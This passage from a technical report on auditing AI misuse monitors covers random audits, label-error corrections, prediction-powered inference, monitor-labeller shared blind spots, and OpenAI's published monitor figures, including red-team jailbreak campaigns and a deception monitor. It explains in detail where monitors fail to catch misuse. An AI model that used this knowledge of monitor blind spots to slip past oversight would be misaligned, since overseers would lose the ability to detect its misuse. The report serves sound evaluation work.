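| High-confidence flags | 6,220 | 376 | 6.0% | 331 | 5,476 |
| Medium-confidence flags | 3,381 | 224 | 6.6% | 132 | 1,992 |
| Unflagged | 34,987 | 361 | 1.03% | 6 | 582 |

The paper reports that 0.1% of unflagged posts were checked, but 361 out of 34,987 is 1.03%. It also reports the 6 disclosures among the 361 posts as a false negative rate of 1.7%. This is an elusion rate, because it is a share of the unflagged posts. The false negative rate is the share of all disclosures that the model missed, or one minus recall.

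If both kinds of flag count, estimated recall is 7,468/8,050, or 93%. The audit found 6 disclosures in 361 posts, a rate with an exact interval of 0.6% to 3.6%. That implies between about 210 and 1,250 missed disclosures and a recall between 86% and 97%. But Luo and colleagues use only the high-confidence flags in their main results, so true disclosures with a medium-confidence flag also count as misses. That lowers recall to 5,476/8,050, or 68%, with an interval of about 63% to 71%. The interval would be slightly wider if it allowed for sampling error among the flagged posts. The false negative rate for the main results is therefore about 32%, not 1.7%.

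The naming error does little harm to the paper's own conclusions. Luo and colleagues used the high-confidence flags to get a conservative count, and the 14% of posts they report as containing a disclosure is indeed below the estimate of about 18% above. In a simulation of classification errors, they relabelled 1.7% of the unflagged posts as disclosures, which is the right way to use an elusion rate. However, a reader who took the 1.7% as one minus recall would believe that the classifier finds 98% of all disclosures.

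The annotators' task was to judge whether each unflagged post was a disclosure the model had missed, so they probably knew that the model had not flagged it. If that made them less willing to call a post a disclosure, the model missed more disclosures than they found.

An audit of only 361 posts was informative because disclosures were common. A random sample of 361 unflagged conversations from the running example would have an 87% chance of containing no misuse.

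### How audits fail

An audit describes the traffic its sample came from, and traffic changes. Suppose users discover a new method that the monitor always misses, which adds 200 cases of misuse. Recall drops from 60% to 50%, but last quarter's audit still gives 60%. Even a second audit may not reveal the drop. With 75,000 labels, it would find about 45 missed cases instead of 30, and a standard significance test would fail to detect a difference of that size more often than not. Labelling some conversations every day keeps the sample current, but 75,000 labels a year is about 205 a day, so a change in recall could take months to show up.

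An audit sample also stops being a fair test once the team uses it to improve the monitor. If the team retrains the monitor on the 30 missed cases that the audit found, the monitor will probably catch all 30, which would raise measured recall to 100%. But the other 370 missed cases may be as hard to catch as before, which would leave true recall at only 63%. Measured recall also becomes inflated, though more slowly, when a team compares many versions on one sample and keeps the best. If 20 versions all have the same true recall, each measurement has a standard error of five points, and the errors are independent, the winner will appear about nine points better than it is. The team can use an old sample for development, but it needs a new one for the accuracy claim.

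Privacy rules can limit a random audit to part of the traffic, because a company may be allowed to run a monitor on conversations that its staff may not read. Suppose the monitor catches 600 cases of misuse, and staff may read every flagged conversation but only those unflagged ones that come from customers who account for four fifths of the traffic. The audit of those customers gives an estimate of 320 missed cases. If the remaining fifth of the traffic has the same rate of missed misuse, it adds 80 cases, and recall is 60%. If the rate there is five times as high, it adds 400, and recall is 45%. Labelling more of the readable conversations cannot show which rate is correct, so the company should either exclude the remaining fifth from its accuracy claim or give a range.

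Some behaviours are too rare for a random audit to estimate how many cases the monitor misses. If ten of the million conversations contained a certain behaviour and the monitor missed four of them, an audit would need about 7.5 million labels to expect 30 finds, which is more than the traffic contains. Lambros and Wilson had a milder version of this problem with a collection of 6,639 incidents. They could not estimate recall for three of their categories and relied entirely on a survey of experts for those. For another category they had a single check of precision, which left a 90% interval from 3% to 78%. A team in this position can use a random audit to put an upper limit on the number of missed cases, but it needs staged examples to find out whether the monitor can detect the behaviour at all.

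## Correcting for mistakes in the labels

A random audit removes the bias that comes from choosing which conversations to label, but the person or model labelling them still makes mistakes. When an audit looks for something that occurs in 0.04% of conversations, even a labeller who is right 99.9% of the time can produce more false alarms than real finds.

### Why false alarms matter more than oversights

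Suppose the tester audits 10,000 random conversations that the monitor did not flag. About 4 of them are misuse. The labeller recognises all 4 but wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless conversations as misuse, which adds about 10. When the tester scales up these 14 cases to all unflagged conversations, the estimate is about 1,400 missed cases instead of 400, and estimated recall falls from 60% to 30%.

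The table shows the expected result for other labellers, assuming that the count of 600 true flags is correct.

| Labeller's mistakes | Marked in 10,000 | Estimated missed cases | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 400 | 60% |
| Overlooks 20% of misuse | 3.2 | 320 | 65% |
| Overlooks half of misuse | 2 | 200 | 75% |
| Wrongly marks 0.01% of harmless conversations | 5 | 500 | 55% |
| Wrongly marks 0.1% | 14 | 1,400 | 30% |
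| Wrongly marks 1% | 104 | 10,400 | 5% |

A labeller can miss at most the 4 real cases, but it can raise a false alarm on any of the other 9,996. Dobi and colleagues make the same point about Pinterest's measurements. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest, about half of what it marks is wrong. Dobi and colleagues therefore write the labelling model's prompt to produce as few false positives as possible while keeping recall above a minimum.

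Precision is less sensitive to labelling mistakes, because misuse is common among flagged conversations. A false positive rate of 0.1% in the labels would add only 2 or 3 cases to the 600 true flags. The rate is probably higher among flagged conversations, since harmless conversations that trigger the monitor tend to resemble misuse, but even a rate of 5% would raise measured precision only from 20% to 24%.

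Human reviewers also mark harmless items as harmful. Dobi and colleagues compared single reviews by trained non-experts with the majority vote of three such reviewers, using expert labels as the truth. The vote lowered the false positive rate by 1.9 percentage points for one policy and 1.3 for another, so single reviewers must have wrongly marked at least that share of the harmless items. The rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower, because the expert-labelled sets probably contain many borderline items, but assuming a rate of 0.1% is still not pessimistic.

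The easiest remedy is to have a second person reread every conversation the labeller marked as misuse. In the audit above, that means 14 more readings, and a careful reader would bring the count back to about 4. Rereading these conversations won't find misuse that the labeller missed. Outsiders who have only the published totals can't do it, and it takes a lot of work when a model has labelled all the traffic.

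### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which needs only the totals and the labeller's error rates. Let *s* be the labeller's sensitivity, the share of real cases it marks, and let *f* now be the labeller's false positive rate rather than the monitor's. If a share *p* of the conversations is misuse, the labeller marks s·p of all conversations correctly and f·(1−p) wrongly:

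measured rate = s·p + f·(1−p) = f + (s−f)·p

Subtracting *f* and dividing by s−f gives

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

In the audit, *s* is 1, *f* is 0.1% and the measured rate is 0.14%, so the true rate is 0.04%/0.999, or about 0.04%. That is 400 missed cases and a recall of 60%. If the labeller also overlooked a tenth of the misuse, the measured rate would be 0.136%, and setting *s* to 0.9 in the formula would give the same true rate.

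The correction works this well only because the example gives the exact value of *f*. In practice, the tester has to estimate *f* by comparing the labeller's verdicts with more reliable labels. If the tester does this on 5,000 harmless conversations, a labeller with a true rate of 0.1% will make 5 mistakes on average.

| Mistakes in 5,000 | Estimated *f* | Corrected rate of misses | Estimated recall |
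|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06% | 0.08% | 43% |
| 4 | 0.08% | 0.06% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 0.04% | 60% |
| 6 | 0.12% | 0.02% | 75% |
| 7 | 0.14% | 0 | 100% |
| 8 | 0.16% | −0.02% | impossible |

All of these counts are quite likely. The correction subtracts two numbers of similar size, so a small error in either is large relative to their difference. The number of marks in the audit also varies by chance. With both sources of error included, the corrected rate is 0.04%, with a standard error of 0.06%.

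Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a medical example. In an East African study, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test gave a false positive for 1 of 32 people without HIV, so *f* was about 3.1%. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. It would have been 5.7% with no false positives among the 32, and negative with two.

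The same thing happens with model judges, which are language models that grade the output of other models. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge whose false positive rate on one dataset was estimated from three labels. Three of the four corrected figures fell below zero, and the paper kept the uncorrected rates as its main result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero. That is harmless for some purposes, but in an audit of unflagged traffic a miss rate of zero means a recall of 100%, so a labeller with a poorly measured error rate could make the monitor look perfect. The paper also recalculates the correction 10,000 times with resampled data and error rates, so its confidence intervals include the uncertainty in both.

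### When Pinterest applies it

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate and monitors the labeller's errors. As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. They also apply it when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect.

In the running audit, *f* is about 70% of the measured rate, so a correction is needed under the rule, though it would be very unstable. For *f* to be less than a tenth of the measured rate, it would have to be under about 0.0045%, or one harmless conversation in 22,000. The uncorrected recall would then be at least 57%, which is close enough for most purposes. But by the rule of three, confirming such a low *f* would take about 67,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. Reliable labels on fewer conversations, 57,000 unflagged ones,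 would be enough to estimate recall directly with a standard error of five points.

Dobi and colleagues estimate *s* and *f* from a random part of the daily sample, which favours items with many views or high risk scores, and reweight the result in the same way as the main estimate. They do this because the labeller may make more mistakes on those items, in which case a test set collected for convenience would give the wrong rates. If the labeller in the running example wrongly marks 2% of the harmless conversations in band C and 0.087% of those in band D, the overall rate is 0.1%, because band D is much larger. Without reweighting, a test set with equal numbers from each band would give an *f* of about 1%, which would make the corrected miss rate negative.

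Most of this validation effort should go to harmless conversations, because uncertainty in a small *f* affects the result most. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the best split between harmless conversations and cases of misuse. For a labeller with *s* at 90% and *f* at 0.1%, the formula gives roughly 70 harmless conversations for every case of misuse.

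### Prediction-powered inference

A second approach skips *s* and *f* and measures the labeller's net error directly. In prediction-powered inference, a model labels a large sample, people label a small random part of it, and the difference between the two on that part corrects the model's total:

estimated rate = share the model marks in the large sample + (share people mark − share the model marks, both in the small sample)

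Suppose a better model labels all 997,000 unflagged conversations. It marks 400 as misuse, of which 40 are harmless, and misses another 40 cases of misuse. People then label a random 20,000 of the conversations, which should contain about 8 cases of misuse but by chance contain 12. From the human labels alone, the tester would estimate 598 missed cases and a recall of 50%. The model marked 11 of the 12 and nothing else in the sample, so its labels differ from the human ones on one conversation in 20,000, or about 50 in all 997,000. Adding these 50 to the model's 400 gives an estimate of 450 missed cases and a recall of 57%. The sample's excess of misuse distorts this estimate less because the tester can detect most of the excess from the model's labels.

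The estimate is correct on average however bad the model is, as long as the human labels are right and some other conditions hold. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) says that people must label a random sample of the same traffic, and that the model must not have been trained on that sample. Otherwise the model's mistakes look rarer than they are and the confidence interval comes out too narrow. Adjusting a labelling prompt until its output matches the human labels, and then using those same human labels for the correction, would cause the same problem.

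A bad model can still make the estimate less certain than human labels alone. Song and colleagues show that when people label only a small fraction of the conversations, the method helps if the variance of the model's labels is less than twice their covariance with the human labels. For a rare behaviour, the variance is close to the share of conversations the model marks as showing the behaviour, and the covariance is close to the share it marks correctly. The method therefore helps when more than half of the conversations the model marks are marked correctly.

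The labeller in the 10,000-conversation audit fails it, since only 4 of its 14 marks were right. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a version that multiplies the model's contribution by a factor λ, so the tester can give a poor model less weight. The best λ reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction ρ², as in Ashouritaklimi and colleagues' correction for active testing. Here, ρ is the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. For rare behaviour, ρ² is roughly the labeller's sensitivity times the share of its marks that are right.

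The next table shows how many unflagged conversations humans must label to get a standard error of five points in recall, if the model labels all 997,000.

| Model labeller | Share of marks that are right | Human labels, plain version | Human labels, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 57,000 | 57,000 |
| Finds all misuse, *f* = 0.1% | 29% | 143,000 | 41,000 |
| Finds 90% of misuse, *f* = 0.004% | 90% | 11,500 | 11,000 |

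The last row is too optimistic. People and the model would disagree on about one of the 11,000 conversations, and there is a 40% chance that they would disagree on none. If they disagreed on none, the standard formula would report almost no uncertainty, even though the model could still have missed up to about 270 cases.

A tester also doesn't know the best λ in advance. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that estimating it from the human labels adds error, and that with few labels and a weak correlation the tuned version does worse than the human labels alone. If both sets of labels followed a bell curve, the correlation between them would have to exceed 1/√(n−2) for the tuned version to do better, where *n* is the number of human labels. That is only 0.14 for 50 labels, but an audit for rare misuse has to estimate λ from a handful of real cases, so its total number of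 labels is a poor guide to how accurate that estimate will be. Mani and colleagues recommend using each half of the labels to choose λ for the other half, because using the same labels to choose λ and to calculate the result tends to make the interval too narrow.

### Corrections for model judges

Researchers have recently applied both methods to benchmarks graded by model judges. Their results set some limits on what a monitoring team can save.

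*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a judge's labels are correct less often than the judged model's answers are good, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In the paper's experiments, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when strong models judged much weaker ones. When harmful behaviour is rare, the limit applies even to very accurate labellers. If 99.96% of unflagged conversations are harmless, for example, it applies to a labeller that is right 99.9% of the time. High agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that a labeller is useful. *The RAT* (2026) added automated judgements to 200 human-labelled examples and similarly found that the judges had high false positive rates and that even large numbers of their labels could not replace a modest amount of human work.

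Which correction is better depends on where the human-labelled set comes from. If people label a random part of the traffic, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. Lee and colleagues allow a set collected elsewhere, and they prefer Rogan–Gladen because it stays correct when the base rate differs between that set and the traffic, provided that *s* and *f* are the same in both.

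The two methods give very different estimates when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a team compares its labeller with people on a set that is half misuse, and the labeller has an *s* of 90% and an *f* of 0.1%. People mark 50% of the set and the labeller marks about 45%. Prediction-powered inference would add this five-point difference to the measured rate of 0.136%, giving an estimate of about 51,000 cases per million. Rogan–Gladen would give the correct figure of 400 per million. However, it requires *s* and *f* to be the same in the set as in real traffic, which is hard to meet because the examples in such a set rarely match real traffic in difficulty.

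In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested whether error rates measured on one model's answers could correct a judge's grades for another model, given that *s* and *f* can change between models. On biology questions, *s*−*f* for one judge was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. Using the same error rates for both models could make the better one appear worse with high statistical confidence. A mismatch in error rates distorts corrected scores more when *s*−*f* is small, so Fiedler advises reporting *s*−*f* for each model, with a confidence interval, before relying on those scores.

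When misuse is rare, a small change in *f* can distort the corrected recall even if s−f is close to 1. Suppose a tester measured *f* at 0.1% last quarter, but users now ask more harmless security questions, which has raised *f* to 0.12%. The measured miss rate rises to 0.16%. Correcting it with the old *f* gives a miss rate of 0.06% instead of the true 0.04%, so recall appears to have dropped from 60% to 50% although the monitor works exactly as before.

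Lee and colleagues also derived the condition under which corrected model labels beat the same number of human labels used directly. None of seven judges met it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers. A labeller that finds all the misuse meets this condition roughly when *f* is below the true rate of misuse, which is 0.04% in unflagged traffic.

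### When the labeller and the monitor share a blind spot

A team may build its monitor and its labeller on the same language model. If that model doesn't recognise some kind of misuse, the monitor won't flag it and the labeller won't label it as misuse, so the reported accuracy won't reflect the miss.

Suppose people check all 3,000 of a monitor's flags and find 600 cases of misuse. A model labels the unflagged traffic, and a second reader removes the model's false alarms. The model would detect 95% of the misuse that the monitor flagged, but it detects only 25% of the 400 cases that the monitor missed. It therefore finds 100 of those cases, and the monitor's measured recall is 600/700, or 86%.

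The Rogan–Gladen correction barely changes the estimated recall. The tester needs known cases of misuse to measure *s*, and the easiest ones to get are the 600 true flags, on which *s* is 95%. With that value, the corrected number of missed cases is 100/0.95, or 105, and the estimated recall is still 85%. The correct value of *s* is 25%, but only someone who has independently found misuse that the monitor missed can measure it.

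Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

share both get wrong = e₁·e₂ + ρ·√(e₁(1−e₁)·e₂(1−e₂))

In the example, the monitor misses 40% of all misuse and the labeller would miss 33%. If their errors were independent, 13% of the misuse would go undetected by both, but the actual figure is 30%, which means their errors have a correlation of 0.73. Gorbett and colleagues found lower correlations when 15 open-weight models judged whether fixed claims were true. With one kind of probe on the models' activations, the average was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families.

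If those correlations carried over to monitoring, and the labeller judged flagged and unflagged traffic the same way, measured recall would be about 72% with a labeller from the monitor's family and 69% with one from another, compared with a true recall of 60%. Choosing a different family would help a little, which fits Gorbett and colleagues' finding that whether two models shared a family made hardly any difference to how often they accepted the same false claim.

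Other work also gives little reason to trust a second model as an independent check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlapped more when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and when they were more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge. More judges don't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used the votes of such panels to compare AI systems. In up to 28% of comparisons, the difference between systems was statistically significant when every vote was counted as independent,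 but not when the test allowed for the correlation.

Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without human labels. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. In the worst case they report, up to 37% of the claims that two models agreed on were false, but this check could prove only that at least 11% were. The check cannot detect a mistake that both models make consistently, such as calling a disguised attack harmless however the question is worded.

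Prediction-powered inference can correct for cases that both the monitor and the labeller miss, but only if the human-labelled sample includes some of them. In the example, both miss 300 cases among the 997,000 unflagged conversations. If people labelled 1,000 conversations at random, there would be a 74% chance that the sample included none of these cases, and the correction would then leave estimated recall at 86%. With 10,000 labels, people would find about three on average, and the chance of finding none would fall to 5%.

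The labellers also have to work without seeing the model's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed those verdicts on its labelling form. For deception, hiding the verdict may not be enough, because a transcript often doesn't show what the monitored model believed. People and models that rely on the same misleading text can make the same mistake, and collecting more labels based on that text will not reveal it.

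## Choosing a correction and reporting the result

Suppose the tester of the running monitor can pay for 10,000 labels, which take about 830 hours of reading at five minutes each. Even with the right weights, the uncertainty in the precision and recall estimates depends heavily on which conversations the tester labels.

### Four ways to spend 10,000 labels

The table compares four designs, assuming that every label is correct.

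| Conversations labelled | Missed cases found, on average | Standard error of recall | Standard error of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random from all traffic | 4 | 15 points | 7 points |
| All 3,000 flagged, 7,000 random unflagged | 3 | 14 points | 0 |
| 800, 700, 1,500 and 7,000 from bands A to D, weighted | 32 | 12 points | 0.5 points |
| The same, with band D split by a second score | 70 | 7 points | 0.5 points |

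The simple random sample contains about 10 cases of misuse and 30 flagged conversations. The standard error is therefore √(0.6 × 0.4/10), or 15 points, for recall and √(0.2 × 0.8/30), or 7 points, for precision.

Sampling by score band leaves little uncertainty about precision. The tester labels all of band A, so its count of 480 cases is exact. The 700 labels from band B give an estimate of 120 cases with a standard error of 16. Divided by the 3,000 flags, that is a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points in precision.

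The recall estimate improves much less, because the monitor's score does not help find the misuse inside band D. Labelling 7,000 conversations there turns up 1.8 cases on average, and each labelled conversation represents 141 in the band. The estimate for band D is 260 missed cases with a standard error of 191, compared with 140 missed cases and a standard error of 22 for band C. Band D accounts for 98% of the variance in estimated recall. Moving 2,000 labels to it from the other bands would lower the error in estimated recall by only about one point.

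A short formula gives the error when the number of true flags is nearly certain:

standard error of recall ≈ recall × (1 − recall) / √m

Here *m* is the effective sample size of the missed cases. The 32 missed cases in the third design have an *m* of only 4.3, because the two or so from band D carry most of the weight. The formula gives an error of 0.24/√4.3, or 12 points. Reducing the error to five points would require an *m* of about 23. The target of about 30 missed cases in an audit therefore applies to cases with equal weights.

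### Adding a second score

To reduce the error further on the same budget, the tester needs another way to find misuse in band D. Suppose the team has a second score, perhaps from a probe trained on different data, that doesn't miss the same kinds of misuse as the monitor. The 10,000 conversations in band D with the highest second scores contain 200 of its 260 cases. The tester labels 2,000 of these conversations and 5,000 of the other 980,000.

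The first group yields about 40 cases, and its estimated total of 200 has a standard error of 28. The remainder yields 0.3 cases on average, and its estimated total of 60 has a standard error of 108. Band C's standard error is 22, so the standard error of the total number of missed cases is √(22² + 28² + 108²), or about 114. The standard error of recall is therefore 600 × 114/1,000², or about 7 percentage points.

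The estimate is correct on average even if the second score is poor, because every conversation in band D still has a known chance of selection. If the score were useless, the error would be about 13.5 points instead of 12, so trying one is a small risk.

A model labeller can also reduce the error. Suppose the tester labels all 3,000 flagged conversations and a random 7,000 unflagged ones, and a model labels all the unflagged traffic as accurately as the better model in the section on label errors. Prediction-powered inference would then reduce the error to about 6 points, although 7,000 human labels would be too few to measure how often the model is wrong.

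### Skewed intervals

These standard errors describe how much the estimate would vary if the tester repeated the exercise many times. They are a poor guide to a single result that depends on one or two finds. The next table shows the possible results of the third design, ignoring the small errors from bands B and C for simplicity.

| Cases found in band D | Chance | Estimated recall | Exact 95% interval |
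|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 81% | 48% to 81% |
| 1 | 29% | 68% | 39% to 81% |
| 2 | 27% | 59% | 34% to 77% |
| 3 | 16% | 52% | 30% to 73% |
| 4 or more | 11% | 46% or less | not shown |

Most of these intervals extend further below the estimate than above it. When there are no finds, the usual formula of two standard errors either side of the estimate gives about 76% to 86%, which excludes the true recall of 60%.

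The second score doesn't remove this problem. There is a 74% chance that the 5,000 labels from the remainder of band D contain no misuse. Estimated recall is then 64%, close to the truth, but the exact interval is 36% to 69%, because finding no misuse in 5,000 labels is compatible with up to about 720 cases among 980,000 conversations. The second score usually gives a better estimate, but the tester can't prove from the sample that it has done so. To raise the lower limit to 50%, the tester would need about 14,000 labels from the remainder, with no misuse among them.

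### Which method repairs which error

| Method | What it needs | What it repairs | What it cannot repair | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate formula | Recall, false positive rate and base rate | A class mix unlike the traffic's | Examples that are unusually easy or hard | Few false flags in the test set; implied flag rate differs from the real one |
| Weighting with recorded probabilities | The probability stored with each label | Oversampling of some conversations | Coverage gaps, wrong labels | A small effective sample size; one label shifts recall by many points |
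| Weighting with estimated probabilities | Features that explain who or what got labelled | Selection that depended only on those features | Selection that depended on the behaviour itself | Different ways of estimating the weights disagree |
| Random audit | Permission to read the traffic, and many labels | Coverage gaps in the audited traffic | Wrong labels, later changes in traffic | Far fewer than 30 missed cases |
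| Rogan–Gladen correction | The labeller's error rates on similar traffic | Label errors that occur at those rates | Error rates that differ in the traffic | A corrected rate near or below zero |
| Prediction-powered inference | Model labels on a large sample, human labels on a random part | The model labeller's mistakes | Mistakes by the human labellers | Few or no disagreements between people and model |
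| Red-teaming | Skilled attackers and time | Lack of evidence about evasion and very rare behaviour | Unknown recall on ordinary traffic | Results that change with the attackers or the mix of attacks |

A tester will often need several of these corrections. In the banded design, for example, weighting corrects for the unequal sampling but not for the labeller's false alarms. A second person could check for those by rereading the unflagged conversations marked as misuse, which would take only about 40 extra readings.

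Testers can also check the weights against totals they already know. The weights of the flagged conversations should add up to roughly 3,000, and all the weights to roughly a million. If either sum is off by more than chance would explain, some of the recorded probabilities are probably wrong.

### Separate figures for ordinary traffic and attack

A developer should report recall on ordinary traffic separately from results under attack. If the monitor catches 60% of ordinary misuse and 50% of red-team requests, the average of 55% matches neither rate, and it would change if the team wrote more red-team requests.

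A result measured under attack should also be reported with the amount of effort the attackers made. OpenAI's system card for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, does this for its cybersecurity monitor. Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and made 21 submissions. Six of these worked on all six test prompts, and another 14 worked on at least four. In a separate campaign of 2,151 hours, red-teamers looked for harmful content that the monitor should have blocked but didn't. They submitted 279 reports, of which expert labellers confirmed 132, or about one confirmed miss for every 16 hours of work. A miss rate can't be calculated from these figures because OpenAI does not report how many harmful attempts the monitor blocked.

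The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, did much better in less time. In about 10 hours, it developed a single-message jailbreak that succeeded on 77.8% of a set of prohibited cybersecurity requests. The monitor's recall on OpenAI's test set of user prompts is also 77.8%, but this is a coincidence. The two figures measure very different things, because the jailbreak counted as successful on a request if any of up to 200 tries worked.

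### Questions to ask about a published figure

- **Traffic and unit:** Which traffic and period does the figure cover, and does it count messages, conversations or users?
- **Definition and threshold:** What counted as the behaviour, and did the monitor run at the threshold it uses in deployment?
- **Selection:** How did each example get into the label set, and does the developer know the probabilities? "Representative" is only a partial answer unless somebody drew the examples at random.
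- **Counts:** How many examples contained the behaviour, and how many were harmless? A recall of 84% from 25 cases has a 95% interval of 64% to 95%.
- **Class mix:** What share of the label set contained the behaviour, and what share of the traffic does?
- **Coverage gaps:** Which conversations had no chance of getting a label?
- **Labels:** Who or what labelled the examples, did they know the monitor's verdict, and how often were they wrong?
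- **Reuse:** Did the team use the same examples to train the monitor or choose its threshold?
- **Date:** When did the team collect the examples, and have the monitor, the traffic or the policy changed since?

The answer on selection is usually the most informative, because it determines which of the other problems are likely. A reader who has a flag rate can also test whether the figures fit together:

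base rate = flag rate × precision / recall

For the running monitor, this gives 0.3% × 0.2/0.6, or 0.1%, which is correct. For OpenAI's deception monitor, which flagged 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses, it gives about 2.0% if the precision and recall from the internal dataset also held in production. An independent estimate far from 2.0% would suggest that they did not hold.

### A model report

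The report below on the running monitor answers these questions. It uses the design with a second score and assumes the most likely kind of result, in which the rest of band D yields no misuse.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target traffic | 1,000,000 conversations from October 2026, counted by conversation |
| Monitor | Version and threshold in use throughout October; team fixed both before sampling |
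| Selection rule | Random sampling within five groups, defined by the monitor's score and a second score |
| Precision | 20% (95% interval 19% to 21%) |
| Recall on ordinary traffic | 64% (95% interval 36% to 69%) |
| Result under attack | Flagged 90 of 100 plain and 160 of 400 disguised red-team requests; attackers got no feedback |
| Coverage gaps | None in the target traffic, which excludes customers whose conversations staff may not read |
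| Labeller error | Reviewers did not see scores. A second reviewer reread all 78 unflagged conversations marked as misuse and rejected 8. Reviewers recognised 95 of 100 known cases mixed into the batch; estimates not corrected for this |
| Reuse | No labels used for training or tuning |
| Date | Labelling finished in November 2026; next audit in January 2027 |

The counts belong in the report too, so that readers can repeat the calculation.

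| Group | Conversations | Labelled | Misuse found | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 800 | 480 | 1 |
| B | 2,200 | 700 | 38 | 3.14 |
| C | 7,000 | 1,500 | 30 | 4.67 |
| D, high second score | 10,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 5 |
| D, remainder | 980,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 196 |

The flagged groups, A and B, represent 480 + 38 × 3.14, or about 599 true flags. The other groups represent 30 × 4.67 + 40 × 5, or about 340 missed cases. Precision is therefore 599/3,000 and recall is 599/939. The last row also shows why the interval for recall extends so far down.

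Readers can use the entry on labeller error to judge how it is likely to affect the results. If reviewers overlooked 5% of the misuse in both flagged and unflagged traffic, correcting for this would leave recall unchanged and raise precision to 21%. But reviewers probably overlook a larger share of the misuse that the monitor missed than of the misuse it flagged, in which case true recall is lower than the estimate.

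### What OpenAI's system cards report

OpenAI has published recall or precision for several monitors in its models' system cards. The earliest figure here is from the April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, although the web version is dated March 2024. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage biology monitor, in which a fast classifier picks out content about biology and a reasoning model then decides whether that content is dangerous. The GPT-5.3-Codex card describes the same arrangement for cybersecurity.

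| Product and date | Monitor | Recall | Precision | How OpenAI chose the test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Biology | 98.7% | not given | 309 conversations that red-teamers had flagged as unsafe |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biology, topic classifier | 96.0% | 73.7% | Resembling production traffic, with synthetic labels |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biology, reasoning monitor | 83.8% | 64.7% | Included an earlier version's misses and borderline cases |
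| GPT-5, August 2025 | Deception | 84% | 81% | Internal dataset; selection not described |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Cyber, topic classifier | over 90% | not given | Resembling production traffic, with synthetic labels |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Cyber, reasoning monitor on prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% | Included an earlier version's misses and borderline cases |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Cyber, reasoning monitor on responses | 88.8% | 24.1% | Included an earlier version's misses and borderline cases |

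The table covers only OpenAI, so it cannot be used to compare developers. It also does not include all of OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists newer documents, including cards for GPT-6 Cyber and for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. The figures from Anthropic and Google in earlier sections come from research papers, which give refusal rates on production traffic or error rates for each kind of test input.

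Only the topic classifiers have figures from examples that resemble production traffic, and those figures measure whether the classifier recognises the subject, not whether it recognises misuse. Their recall is also partly a design choice, because OpenAI set the thresholds to give a recall of at least 95% for biology and 90% for cybersecurity. The labels were synthetic, which presumably means that a model produced them. If so, content that both the labelling model and the classifier failed to recognise would not count as a miss.

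OpenAI tested the reasoning monitors on deliberately difficult examples, which experts labelled by hand. Recall on ordinary misuse may well be higher than the table shows, because an earlier version of the monitor had already misclassified some of the test examples. Precision on ordinary traffic could be higher or lower than the table shows. The borderline examples lower the measured figure, but misuse probably makes up a much larger share of the test set than of ordinary traffic, which raises it.

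These differences make comparisons between rows misleading. The reported recall of OpenAI's biology monitoring fell from 98.7% in April 2025 to 83.8% in July, but this doesn't show that the monitoring got worse, because the April test used conversations from red-teamers and the July test included known misses. The April figure comes from 4 misses in 309 conversations, so its 95% interval is about 96.7% to 99.6% if the conversations are independent. OpenAI notes that the April test did not simulate attackers who change strategy after the monitor blocks them.

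OpenAI doesn't give the number of examples or the class mix for the reasoning monitors, but the precision figures set an upper limit on the share of harmful examples. A monitor's precision is always above that share if it flags harmful examples more often than harmless ones. Harmful content must therefore have made up less than 37% of the prompts and less than 24% of the responses in the cybersecurity test. Without the exact shares, a reader can't calculate the false positive rate or convert the precision to another base rate.

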